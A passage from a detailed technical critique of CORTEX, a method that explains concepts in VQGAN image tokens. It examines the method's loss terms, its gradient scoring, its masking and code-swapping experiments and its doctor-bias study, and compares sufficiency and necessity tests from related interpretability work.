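where $\alpha$ is a weight that the user sets. The user also chooses a region of the grid, and only the rows for that region change. In their main test, Yang and colleagues used a 4 × 4 region, which leaves 16 rows to adjust. The search might start from a picture of a water ouzel, with "goldfinch" as the target. At the end, the code with the highest value in each row becomes part of the explanation.

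This search is a good way to find an edit that the extractor scores as more goldfinch-like. It gives weaker evidence about how VQGAN makes goldfinches, because the loss doesn't favour codes that VQGAN would use. The search can even return one of the 15,411 codes that the model doesn't use.

### Comparing the terms

The bottleneck loss from earlier was

$$\mathrm{CE} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_X\, D\big(p(z \mid X)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

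where CE is the cross-entropy of an extractor that receives only the kept tokens $Z$. CORTEX has the first term, but its extractor receives the whole grid. The loss therefore gives a lower bound on the information about the class in all 256 tokens together. It gives no such bound for the 20 that the method selects.

CORTEX has no second term to penalize the information let through, so in effect $\beta$ is 0 and keeping every token is an optimal choice. Simply adding the term to the extractor's loss would do nothing, because the extractor receives the whole grid whatever its weights are. The term would be constant, with a gradient of zero.

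| | Bottleneck on tokens | CORTEX, sample level | CORTEX, codebook level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Information that the kept tokens carry about the concept | Slope of the extractor's probability at each token | The extractor's probability for the concept |
| Penalty | Bits kept about the grid | None | Squared norm of the embedding |
| Size of the set | Depends on $\beta$ | $n$ tokens, then $k$ codes | Number of positions in the region |

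Selecting a fixed number of tokens doesn't by itself rule out an information bottleneck. L2X also fixes the number of features, but it maximizes a bound on the information they carry together. CORTEX scores each token separately and never evaluates the set, so if the 20 highest-scoring tokens all show the same patch of yellow feathers, it returns all 20, even if one would be enough.

The squared norm, which looks more like a compression term, measures the length of the codebook vectors. In the toy codebook with entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the three codes have squared norms of 0, 1 and 4, regardless of how much information each one carries.

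The squared norms can be read as bits if the codes have suitable frequencies. Under a reference distribution $r$, keeping a code $s$ exactly takes $-\log_2 r(s)$ bits. If the three codes had frequencies of 64%, 32% and 4%, they would take 0.64, 1.64 and 4.64 bits, which are their squared norms plus a constant. In general, the squared norm would measure bits, up to a constant, if a code's frequency halved each time its squared norm rose by 1. Yang and colleagues give no evidence that VQGAN's codebook has this property, and they describe the term only as regularization.

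Using the real code frequencies would be easy, and it would keep the search away from codes that VQGAN never uses, since a code with zero frequency would take infinitely many bits to encode. The method would still search for one good grid, though. Mutual information is defined over a distribution of grids, so the result wouldn't be a bottleneck in the strict sense.

### Does a classifier discard irrelevant information anyway?

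Yang and colleagues argue that the extractor doesn't need a compression term. To predict the class accurately, it has to find the informative features and discard the others, so they say that its design "inherently aligns" with the bottleneck principle. The argument has some merit, because the extractor turns 65,536 numbers into 1,000 probabilities, and predicting the class requires little of what the tokens record about the perch and the light.

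But cross-entropy depends only on the prediction. If a hidden layer holds a background detail that later layers ignore, removing the detail doesn't change the loss. And if thistles help identify goldfinches, the extractor can lower its loss by using them. Yang and colleagues cite VIBI as evidence that compression makes representations easier to interpret, but VIBI uses an explicit penalty to achieve that compression.

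Researchers have long disputed whether networks compress without such a penalty. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks on a yes-or-no task with 12 binary inputs, using only cross-entropy. They estimated how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and about the answer during training. Information about the answer rose quickly, and then information about the input fell for most of the training. They attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a random sample of the data, and believed that it largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

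Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that this compression doesn't happen in every network, so training alone doesn't guarantee that the extractor will compress its input. They reproduced the compression with the original activation function, tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. With ReLU, which has no upper limit, the measured information about the input rose throughout training.

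They attribute the fall mostly to the measurement method. A hidden value in a network without noise can carry infinitely many bits about a continuous input, so the 2017 experiments first sorted each value into one of 30 bins. As the weights grow, a tanh unit saturates and nearly all its values land in the two end bins, which leaves about one bit. A ReLU unit's positive values instead spread over more and more bins.

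Saxe and colleagues also found the same compression in tanh networks without randomness in the updates. Some of their networks did well on new data without compressing, and a tanh network that compressed still overfitted.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated the information incorrectly, and produced a ReLU network that did compress. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided the argument over estimates by training networks whose units could take at most 256 values, which let them calculate the information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. The last hidden layer also compressed in networks with tanh units, but no hidden layer compressed in those with ReLU units.

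The convolutional and residual extractors in CORTEX use ReLU, so from this result we might expect compression in their class probabilities but not in earlier layers. But Lorenzen and colleagues used small, fully connected networks, and the evidence for larger convolutional ones is mixed. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reports that information in the layers of VGG16 first rose and then fell over 1,000 passes through a set of small photographs. VGG16 is a convolutional ReLU network, so this is probably the best evidence for Yang and colleagues' view.

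A network's shape can also cause it to lose information, whatever it has learned. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine ImageNet classifiers. In seven of them, excluding layers that process one position at a time, the recoverable share of the variation fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. The loss depended strongly on how narrow a layer was relative to the variety of its inputs. The difference between trained and random layers varied between architectures.

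Directly measuring compression in the CORTEX extractor would be difficult. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) studied 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units are either on or off. Most compressed by at least 25%, but compression didn't consistently go with better results on new data. They also calculated that 10,000 samples give a reliable estimate for only about ten such units. By the same rule, CORTEX's 300,000 validation images would be enough for about 12, and its convolutional extractor has layers of 4,096 units that aren't binary.

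One of Saxe and colleagues' experiments supports a weaker version of the claim. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that didn't. During training, information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while total information about the input kept increasing. A classifier can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant features without compressing its input overall. The extractor may well do this, which would help the gradients pick out the bird. But a bottleneck would also remove redundant information, such as a second view of the same feathers.

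Compression inside the extractor wouldn't select any tokens, because it would happen in the hidden layers, after all 256 tokens have gone in. CORTEX selects tokens entirely by ranking them by gradient.

### Evidence for and against a concept

The token importance score uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish evidence for a concept from evidence against it. Suppose a position holds the code (0, 2) from the toy codebook and we replace it with (0, 0). The extractor's probability of "goldfinch" should fall by about 0.6 if the gradient is (0, 0.3) and rise by about 0.6 if the gradient is (0, −0.3). The token scores 0.3 in both cases. The top 20 tokens of a goldfinch picture can therefore include one for a patch of grey feathers that lowers the extractor's probability of "goldfinch".

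Dropping the absolute value wouldn't fix this, because codebook vectors can have negative entries. With a gradient of (0, −0.3) and a code of (0, −2), the token supports the concept even though the gradient's nonzero entry is negative. The sign of a token's effect depends on the gradient, the code and the code's replacement. The earlier estimate for replacing $a$ with $b$, $g \cdot (b-a)$, uses all three. It is negative for tokens that support the concept and positive for tokens that count against it, but it would require choosing a replacement, which the CORTEX score avoids.

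### Slopes between codes

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but a token can only switch from one code to another. The extractor also isn't trained on the vectors between codes, so the training data don't directly constrain its gradient there.

Take a grid with a single token and two codes, at 0 and 1. Here are two possible extractors:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x - \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}$$

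Both $f$ and $g$ give 0 for the first code and 1 for the second, so they agree on every picture the generator can make. But at either code, the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is 0, so CORTEX without noise would score the token as important for one extractor and irrelevant for the other. Adding noise helps because averaging over a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the slope of $g$ to 0.55, but the two scores still differ. Real networks are probably less contrived than $g$, but good predictions on real grids still don't guarantee meaningful gradients.

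Swapping in real codes would avoid the problem. With 20 replacements at each position, drawn at their usual frequencies, scoring a picture takes 5,120 runs of the extractor. The average change in probability would have the right sign and depend only on grids of real codes, although VQGAN would rarely produce some of those grids. This method would still score one token at a time, so two redundant tokens could both appear unimportant.

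### The smallest change that would make it a bottleneck

Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem. These classifiers first predict named attributes, such as wing colour, and then use them to predict the class. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that nothing in such a model forces the internal value for an attribute to exclude other information. The paper adds a network that predicts each internal value from its attribute alone. Training rewards accurate predictions, which discourages the value from carrying anything else.

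For CORTEX, the smallest change would be to put a mask between the grid and the extractor and charge for whatever gets through. The version below is derived here from the bounds given earlier. Each code $s$ gets a probability $\lambda_s$ of passing the mask. Otherwise the extractor receives a special "blank" vector at that position. We then train the extractor and the values of $\lambda$ together to decide whether a picture shows a goldfinch, using the loss

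$$\mathrm{CE} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_X\sum_{i=1}^{256}\left[\lambda\log_2\frac{1}{r(s_i)} + \lambda\log_2\frac{\lambda}{\rho} + (1-\lambda)\log_2\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho}\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the code at position $i$, $\lambda$ is short for $\lambda_{s_i}$, $r(s_i)$ is the code's usual frequency and $\rho$ is the share of positions that we expect to keep. The first part of the bracket penalizes the information in the code itself. The other two parts penalize the information that the pattern of blanks reveals, which the penalty in the four-token example left out. Together, the three parts are an upper bound on the information that the masked grid carries about the original.

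With $\rho$ at 10%, always keeping a feather code that makes up one token in 1,024 uses 13.3 bits per occurrence, while always keeping a sky code that makes up one token in eight uses 6.3 bits. Always dropping either code uses 0.15 bits. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, a feather token is worth keeping only if it lowers the extractor's average surprisal by more than about 0.26 bits, given the other tokens that are kept.

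This adds only 973 learnable parameters for the codes VQGAN uses, plus the blank vector. The codes with $\lambda$ close to 1 would replace the list of the $k$ most frequent codes, and $\beta$ would determine how many there are. The extractor would also learn to work with incomplete grids. To choose tokens separately for each image, a small network could compute $\lambda$ for each position from the whole grid. The loss would stay the same, as long as that network doesn't receive the label.

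## What did the CORTEX experiments show?

Yang and colleagues tested CORTEX without any such mask or penalty. They measured how well the extractors read VQGAN's tokens. They also covered parts of finished pictures, swapped codes in pictures of birds, and used CORTEX to look for bias in DALL-E mini, an open text-to-image generator.

The convolutional extractor classified 53.07% of pictures correctly, the residual one 51.43% and the transformer 48.71%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time. The correct class was among the convolutional extractor's top five predictions for 77.73% of pictures.

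These figures look better next to those of ordinary classifiers, which use the decoded pixels. The four that Yang and colleagues used labeled between 55.6% and 59.0% of VQGAN's pictures correctly. One of them, ResNet-50, scored 56.1%, whereas Schulz and colleagues found it to be 76.0% accurate on photographs. So Yang and colleagues are probably right that VQGAN's own mistakes explain much of the shortfall. The comparison slightly favors the extractors, because they were trained on VQGAN's pictures and the classifiers were trained on photographs.

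The mistakes carry over into the token lists. The method ranks a picture's tokens by the gradient of the goldfinch probability and adds the top 20 to the goldfinch count, even when the extractor labels the picture a teapot or VQGAN failed to draw a goldfinch. Leaving out pictures that the extractor gets wrong would be an easy fix, but Yang and colleagues don't report trying it.

### Covering patches of a single picture

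In the single-image test, Yang and colleagues masked the patches under the five highest-scoring tokens and recorded how confident the outside classifiers remained in the class. They repeated this in steps of five up to 50 tokens, about a fifth of the picture, and masked the same number of random patches for comparison. On both vision transformers in their published graph, confidence fell faster with the high-scoring patches masked than with the random ones masked.

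Random patches are a weak baseline. If a goldfinch fills 64 of the 256 positions, 20 random patches cover about five patches of bird, while any method that can find the bird covers 20, even if it can't distinguish a wing from a tail. Masking a square in the middle of the picture might do nearly as well. A harder comparison would use random patches from the bird, or the patches that score highest on an outside classifier's saliency map.

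The convolutional and residual extractors gave similar curves, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that different networks attend to similar tokens. But two extractors could pick different parts of the bird and still give the same curve. Counting the tokens that both pick would be a more direct test. Two random sets of 20 tokens within that 64-patch bird would share about six, so an overlap of 15 would be good evidence that the extractors favor similar tokens. The transformer extractor did worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its lower accuracy.

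Their example pictures are encouraging. High-scoring tokens fall on the red crown of a black grouse and the flame of a candle, and the highlighted tokens in each row of examples all have the same code, as an explanation in terms of codes requires. But Yang and colleagues chose the examples, and each picture shows only one of its high-scoring tokens.

The masking also happens after the decoder has finished, so it shows which parts of the image the outside classifiers rely on. It doesn't show what the decoder would have produced with a different token at that position.

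### Covering every patch that holds a listed code

The concept-level test used the list of 100 codes for each class. In every test picture of a goldfinch, for example, Yang and colleagues masked each patch whose token held a code on the goldfinch list. For comparison, they masked patches using the 100 most frequent codes in goldfinch pictures, chosen without an extractor. Because those codes are more common, this masked more of the picture. The table gives the accuracy before masking and the number of percentage points lost.

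| Outside classifier | Accuracy before masking | Loss, convolutional extractor (42 patches) | Loss, transformer extractor (46 patches) | Loss, frequent codes (64 patches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.6% | 45.4 | 42.4 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 56.1% | 46.6 | 43.1 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 58.0% | 36.0 | 32.7 | 33.2 |

The residual extractor's results are within 0.2 points of the convolutional one's.

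On ResNet-50, masking the tokens in the convolutional extractor's lists lowered accuracy by 4.7 points more than masking the frequent codes, while covering a third fewer patches. This is better evidence than the single-image test, because the frequent codes also came from goldfinch pictures and covered a larger area. On the two vision transformers, the transformer extractor's lists lowered accuracy slightly less than the frequent codes did, though they also covered fewer patches.

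Frequency is still a weak baseline, because Yang and colleagues expected it to pick out background. A stronger baseline, which requires only counting, would rank codes by how much more often they occur in goldfinch pictures than in other pictures. Suppose a sky code appears 30 times in the average goldfinch picture and 28 times in the average other picture. Its ratio is only 1.07. A wing code that appears 0.3 times in the average goldfinch picture and 0.003 times in the average other picture has a ratio of 100, so it would go to the top. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the 4.7 points comes from the extractor's gradients and how much from avoiding codes that are common everywhere.

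The choice of classifier matters much more than the choice of list. With the convolutional extractor's lists, the score fell by 46.6 points on ResNet-50 but only 9.5 on ViT-B/16, while the lists never differed by more than 5 points on any one classifier.

The masking itself probably causes some of the loss. ViT-B/16 cuts a picture into squares 16 pixels wide, the same size as a token's patch, so a mask can cover some squares and leave the others untouched. ViT-B/32 uses squares 32 pixels wide. If 42 masked patches were scattered at random and the grids lined up, about half of ViT-B/32's squares would contain some masked area, compared with 16% of ViT-B/16's. This could explain why ViT-B/32 lost so much more, regardless of which codes were on the list. Masking 42 random patches would show how much accuracy each classifier loses from masking alone, but Yang and colleagues report random masks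 only for the single-image test.

The ViT-B/16 result is also evidence against treating the listed codes as a necessary set. The classifier still got 49.5% of pictures right with every listed code masked, compared with 59.0% before masking, so the remaining patches were enough to identify the class in most of the pictures it could identify before. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the extractors preserve the essential tokens and filter out the irrelevant ones. A test that only removes the selected tokens can't establish that the extractors filter out the irrelevant ones.

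### Swapping codes and decoding again

The codebook-level test changes the tokens themselves. Yang and colleagues chose ten bird classes that VQGAN generates well and paired them, such as goldfinch with water ouzel. For each of 500 pictures, 50 per class, the search replaced the codes in a 4 × 4 region (16 of the 256 tokens) to raise the extractor's probability for the other bird in the pair. The decoder then generated a new picture from the edited grid, and the four outside classifiers scored that picture.

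The comparison method adjusted the 16 vectors directly, without restricting them to codebook entries, then replaced each with its nearest code. The table gives average probabilities with the convolutional extractor.

| Outside classifier | Original bird, before | Original bird, after CORTEX | Target bird, before | Target bird, after CORTEX | Target bird, after the rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
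| ResNet-18 | 0.795 | 0.505 | 0.016 | 0.178 | 0.143 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.780 | 0.498 | 0.011 | 0.176 | 0.133 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.766 | 0.529 | 0.003 | 0.131 | 0.098 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.758 | 0.519 | 0.003 | 0.115 | 0.093 |

Yang and colleagues report the rival's change for ResNet-50 as −0.122, which must be a misprint because a probability of 0.011 can't fall that far. The table uses +0.122, assuming the sign is wrong.

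Unlike the masking tests, this test changes the decoder's input. The decoder and the other 240 tokens stay the same, so any difference between the two pictures comes from the new codes. The search used only the extractor, but the target's probability also rose in four other networks, which suggests that the codes weren't just exploiting a quirk of the extractor. This is the best evidence in the paper that the codes CORTEX finds can affect what a picture shows.

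The effect is modest, though. After the edit, ResNet-18 still gives the original bird nearly three times the probability of the target on average. The target's average probability is 0.178, so it can exceed one half in at most 36% of the pictures. Yang and colleagues describe the rise as about elevenfold on ResNet-18, and more than fortyfold on ViT-B/16 with the residual extractor. These multiples are large mainly because the starting probabilities are tiny.

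On ResNet-18, the probability of the original species fell by 0.290, while the target's rose by 0.162. The other 0.128 went to other classes, so some of the edits may simply have made the bird harder to recognize. Putting sixteen random codes in the same region would show how much of the fall comes from damage alone. Random codes would be unlikely to raise the probability of one particular species tenfold, so the target's rise is more convincing than the original's fall.

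The rival method can lose its progress in the final step, when it replaces the result of its search with the nearest code. In the toy codebook with entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), suppose the extractor's probability for the target rises with the second number. The direct search might end at (0.4, 0.9), but the nearest code is (0, 0), so the final step loses the whole gain. CORTEX beat this method with both extractors on all four classifiers, which is a good reason to search among real codes from the start. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the codes CORTEX found also appear in VQGAN's own pictures of the target bird.

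The birds are also a favourable case. The outside classifiers recognized 84.6% to 90.2% of these pictures before editing, compared with 55.6% to 59.0% across all classes. The original and the target are both birds, so the search can reuse most of the body. Turning a teapot into a goldfinch with 16 tokens would be much harder. But Yang and colleagues describe the region as fixed. If that means the same place in every picture, it may sometimes miss the bird's most distinctive parts, which would make the averages too low.

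The CORTEX paper also includes a few edits in which the region covers the bird's head. The beak gradually changes shape and colour while the rest of the bird stays much the same, as we'd expect when most of the tokens don't change.

Yang and colleagues left the transformer extractor out of this test because, they say, it has significantly more parameters than the others and would take too long. But going by the layer sizes in their appendix, it has about 39 million parameters, while the convolutional extractor has about 72 million. The search might still be slower with a transformer, but the number of parameters doesn't seem to be the reason.

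### Counting codes in pictures of doctors

For the bias study, Yang and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures from each of two prompts, "A black doctor in the hospital" and "A white doctor in the hospital". They did the same for male and female doctors. An extractor choosing between the two skin colours was right 99.95% of the time, and one choosing between the genders was right 99.7% of the time.

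They then made a list of ten codes for each group, in the same way as for the ImageNet classes. They generated 2,000 pictures from the neutral prompt "A doctor in the hospital" and counted how many tokens in each picture held a code from each list.

| Top tokens taken per training picture | White-doctor codes per neutral picture | Black-doctor codes per neutral picture | Ratio | Male-doctor codes per neutral picture | Female-doctor codes per neutral picture | Ratio |
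|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.80 | 2.35 | 2.0 | 7.37 | 3.27 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.61 | 2.18 | 3.0 | 8.27 | 3.43 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 8.55 | 2.32 | 3.7 | 5.65 | 3.45 | 1.6 |

For skin colour, Yang and colleagues highlight 8.55 and 2.32, and say white-doctor codes appear nearly four times as often. For gender, they highlight 8.27 and 3.43. Each pair comes from the row with the largest ratio for that attribute. The generated doctors are the same in every row, but the ratio for skin colour ranges from 2.0 to 3.7 depending on how many tokens are used to make the lists.

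The ratio of white-doctor codes to black-doctor codes can differ from the ratio of white doctors to black doctors in the pictures. Suppose white-doctor codes appear 10 times in a typical picture of a white doctor and 7 times in one of a black doctor, perhaps because some of them also serve for coats and walls. Suppose black-doctor codes appear once and 4 times respectively. If half of the neutral pictures show white doctors and half show black doctors, the average picture contains 8.5 white-doctor codes and 2.5 black-doctor codes. These are almost the published figures, even though the generator in this example has no bias between the two groups.

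The lists could also differ in how much of each group's appearance they capture. *Understand Before You Generate* (2025) points out that a tokenizer like VQGAN's may give an object entirely different tokens after the image is transformed. If one group's features are spread evenly over 10 codes and the other's over 40, a list of ten codes captures all of the first group's features but only a quarter of the second's. The first group would then seem four times as common as the second even if both were equally common.

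The missing control is to count the same codes in pictures where we know the prompt. Let $a$ be the average number of white-doctor codes in pictures from the white-doctor prompt, $b$ the number in pictures from the black-doctor prompt, and $m$ the number in neutral pictures. If every neutral picture resembles one of the two sets, the share that shows white doctors is

$$p = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

In the invented example, this gives $(8.5-7)/(10-7)$, or one half. Yang and colleagues had 1,000 held-out pictures from each prompt and could have made this correction. Running the extractor on the 2,000 neutral pictures and counting its answers, then having people check a sample, would be simpler still. The check matters because the word "white" in a prompt could also change the coats or the walls, and an extractor could reach 99.95% by relying on those changes.

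The generator may well be biased. Yang and colleagues say that the neutral prompt consistently produces white male doctors, but they don't report a count of them. That count would be much stronger evidence than the count of codes.

Their measure of effect size has a separate problem. Cliff's delta compares every value in one group with every value in the other. Yang and colleagues print it as

$$\delta = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\big[I(x_i > y_j) + 0.5\, I(x_i = y_j)\big] - N_xN_y/2}{N_xN_y}$$

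where $I$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the sizes of the groups. If every $x$ is larger than every $y$, the double sum equals $N_xN_y$ and the result is 0.5. The formula therefore runs from −0.5 to 0.5, although Yang and colleagues say that it runs from −1 to 1. The usual definition, the share of pairs in which $x$ is larger minus the share in which $y$ is larger, is exactly twice as big.

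So the reported value of 0.456 for skin colour could mean two things. If the calculation followed the usual definition, the white-doctor count is higher in 72.8% of comparisons, with ties counting as half, and the effect is medium on the scale that Yang and colleagues cite. If it followed the printed formula, the count is higher in 95.6% of comparisons, and the effect is very large. Delta compares counts of codes, so it doesn't measure how many of the doctors are white.

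### Tests that are missing

None of the CORTEX experiments keeps only the selected tokens. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), which studies models that produce text from images, uses one score to find a small set of image regions that is enough to produce the target, and another to find a small set whose removal makes the target much less likely. A similar test of sufficiency for CORTEX would keep the top 20 tokens of a goldfinch picture, replace the other 236 with codes from a picture of something else, and decode the result. If outside classifiers still labeled the image a goldfinch, the 20 tokens would be close to a sufficient set.

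Yang and colleagues also don't compare CORTEX with another attribution method. The baselines they say it outperforms are random patches, frequent codes and the direct search over vectors. The obvious methods to compare it with are a plain gradient, integrated gradients and a bottleneck such as IBA, all applied to the same tokens. Without those comparisons, we know that the ranking is better than chance but not whether it is better than the alternatives.

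In a summary for general readers, Yang and colleagues say that CORTEX helps find the tokens that are most important for generating a concept. The predictor chooses those tokens, but no experiment changes a token or anything else while the predictor is running. Later work on other generators does make changes at that stage. Huang (2026), in *LOCUS*, copies internal states from a run with the prompt "a red car" into a run with "a blue car" and checks whether the car's colour changes. Jiang and colleagues replace the prompt with a neutral one at selected positions and check whether the concept disappears.

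No one seems to have independently replicated CORTEX, and neither Huang nor Jiang and colleagues name it in their reviews of related work. Yang and colleagues say their code is public. Two of the controls missing from the concept-level test need only generated pictures and existing classifiers. One is masking 42 random patches, and the other is ranking codes by how distinctive they are.

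## When does the selected set faithfully preserve the output or concept signal?

The CORTEX paper deleted the selected tokens in its masking tests but did not test keeping only those tokens. The two kinds of test can support opposite conclusions about the same set.

### Keeping and deleting

In the two-token extractor from the saliency example, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(8(t_1+t_2)-4)$, the wing or the head alone gives a goldfinch probability of 0.982. The wing is therefore a sufficient set but not a necessary one, because the head remains when we delete the wing. The probability falls to 0.018 only when we delete both tokens.

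Changing the 4 to a 12 reverses the result. The extractor now gives 0.982 with both tokens and 0.018 with either one alone, so the wing is necessary for the signal but not sufficient.

Schulz and colleagues discuss another weakness of deletion. Neural networks are sensitive to small changes, so covering a tile can disrupt a classifier even if the tile contains nothing meaningful. Their degradation test therefore also removes the lowest-scoring tiles first, which favours methods that find sufficient regions.

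EAGLE, the method in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, combines a score for each test into one objective, which would also work for tokens. For a set $S$ chosen from all the image regions $V$, and a single target word, EAGLE maximizes

$$F(S) = p(\text{target} \mid S) + \big[1 - p(\text{target} \mid V \setminus S)\big]$$

The first term is high when $S$ is sufficient, and the second when $S$ is necessary. In the original two-token extractor, the empty set scores 0.018, one token scores 1.000 and both tokens score 1.982. EAGLE's objective would therefore select both the wing and the head, whereas a bottleneck would usually select only one.

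The paper tested each term separately on image captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model that takes images and text. EAGLE divided each image into 64 regions and repeatedly added the region that raised the objective most. The scores measure how the probability of the caption's words changes as regions are added or removed in that order.

| Objective | Score when adding regions (higher is better) | Score when removing regions (lower is better) |
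|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |
| Best of two gradient-based methods | 0.561 | 0.507 |

Searching for sufficiency alone gave clearly worse results on removal, as did searching for necessity alone on addition. Using both terms matched the better result on both, so there seems to be little reason to drop either. EAGLE's lead over the gradient methods is less informative because EAGLE directly optimizes nearly the same quantities the test measures.

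The greedy search is slow. EAGLE took 436 seconds per image, compared with 22 and 63 seconds for the two gradient methods. For an image generator, each trial would require decoding two pictures.

### What to put in place of the removed tokens

Both tests need something to fill the empty positions. If the network wasn't trained on anything like the filler, its output may change because the input is unfamiliar, even if no important information is missing.

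Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information about the class, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

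ROAR, a retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, evaluates explanation methods. It removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. If the explanation is good, accuracy should fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels.

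A variant that squares each noisy gradient before averaging did far better than random. CORTEX averages the gradients and then takes the absolute value, so squaring them first would be an easy change to try.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of retraining. The new network isn't the one we want to explain, and if several features are redundant, its accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. They also tried keeping the highest-scoring pixels and retraining, but this barely distinguished one method from another. A network retrained on even a random 10% of the pixels reaches 63.53% accuracy, so almost any selection looks sufficient. Twenty-six tokens are about 10% of a VQGAN grid, so passing a keep-only test is weak evidence for a set of that size unless random tokens do clearly worse.

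The random tokens also need to have a shape similar to that of the selected tokens. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) ran the retraining test on photographs of 200 bird species. The new network was 62.0% accurate after 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but only 5.3% accurate after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. The rectangle would therefore score as a much better explanation, even though neither choice uses any information about the network.

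Blurring an importance map makes the removed pixels clump together in much the same way. It can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet in 81 comparisons on three datasets, blurring improved the average score 76 times with one type of filter and 74 with another, though some of the improvements were small. Clumping may also explain part of the success of the squared gradients, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these tended to remove whole objects.

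*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the retraining test on bottleneck maps, using a set of small photographs. With integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed, whereas IBA and a version called InputIBA found pixels that mattered. Two methods with smoother maps did slightly better, and smoothing InputIBA's map closed the gap. The bottleneck maps probably find something real, but small differences in score between them and other smooth maps mean little.

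#### Fillers for a token grid

Grey patches are the easiest filler, but they leave the decoder out of the test, as they did in the CORTEX experiments.

Random codes test the decoder. Drawing them uniformly from VQGAN's whole codebook would be a mistake, because the model never uses most of it. Drawing them at their usual frequencies avoids the unused codes, but neighbouring codes still won't fit together. A patch of sky might land between a feather and a teapot handle, which rarely happens in the photographs the decoder was trained on.

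Masked generators such as MaskGIT have a mask symbol for blank positions, and their predictors are trained on many partly blank grids. But the decoder never receives the symbol, so we have to fill the blanks before decoding an image. Next-token generators have no such symbol. *Understand Before You Generate* notes that adding one doesn't suit them, because they need the preceding image tokens to predict the next. Its training method instead blocks the predictor's attention to some tokens. An ordinary VQGAN predictor hasn't been trained with blocked attention either.

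Filling the blanks with the predictor produces the most natural-looking pictures. But if the predictor is still conditioned on the label "goldfinch", it can draw a new goldfinch around any 20 tokens we keep, so we need to give it a neutral label or a different one.

Even then, a thistle token could pass the test if thistles appear mainly with goldfinches, because a predictor given the thistle may add the bird on its own. Passing would show that the thistle carries information about the concept, but not that the decoder uses it to draw the bird. Raster-order generators have another problem, because the predictor conditions only on earlier positions. If we keep a beak token in row 8, the tokens filled in for rows 1 to 7 will not depend on it.

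For testing the decoder, it seems best to take the fillers from a finished picture of another class, such as a tench. These fillers are all real codes, most keep their usual neighbours, and they cannot restore the bird. Seams will appear where the two pictures meet, so the test should use several donor pictures.

### When the positions reveal the answer

A selector that takes each picture as input could encode the answer in its choice of positions. For example, suppose the picture shows a goldfinch when two codes, A and B, match and a tench when they differ.

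Now train a selector that sees both codes and keeps one, together with an extractor that sees only the result. They can arrive at this scheme:

| Full grid | Picture | What the extractor receives |
|---|---|---|
| A A | Goldfinch | A, blank |
| B B | Goldfinch | B, blank |
| A B | Tench | blank, B |
| B A | Tench | blank, A |

The extractor can identify the animal every time just by checking which side is blank. The explanation therefore appears to have found a single token that identifies the animal, even though the token itself carries zero bits of information about it.

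Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this happening in L2X. On handwritten digits, L2X kept one pixel per image, and its second network identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a classifier given all 784 pixels. The value of a single pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well, so the pixel's position must have encoded the digit.

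They also proved that the objective itself causes the problem. Suppose the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of features kept. The best solution then keeps at most one feature. VQGAN has 1,000 classes and 256 positions, so the choice of one position isn't enough to encode the class, but the choice of two is, because there are 32,640 possible pairs.

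Their remedy is an evaluator, EVAL-X, which learns to predict the class from randomly masked inputs. Each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, regardless of the class, so the evaluator can't learn a code from the pattern of blanks. In the two-position example, a lone A on the left appears equally often with goldfinches and tench, so the evaluator gives each a probability of 50%. The selector's apparent accuracy then drops from 100% to 50%.

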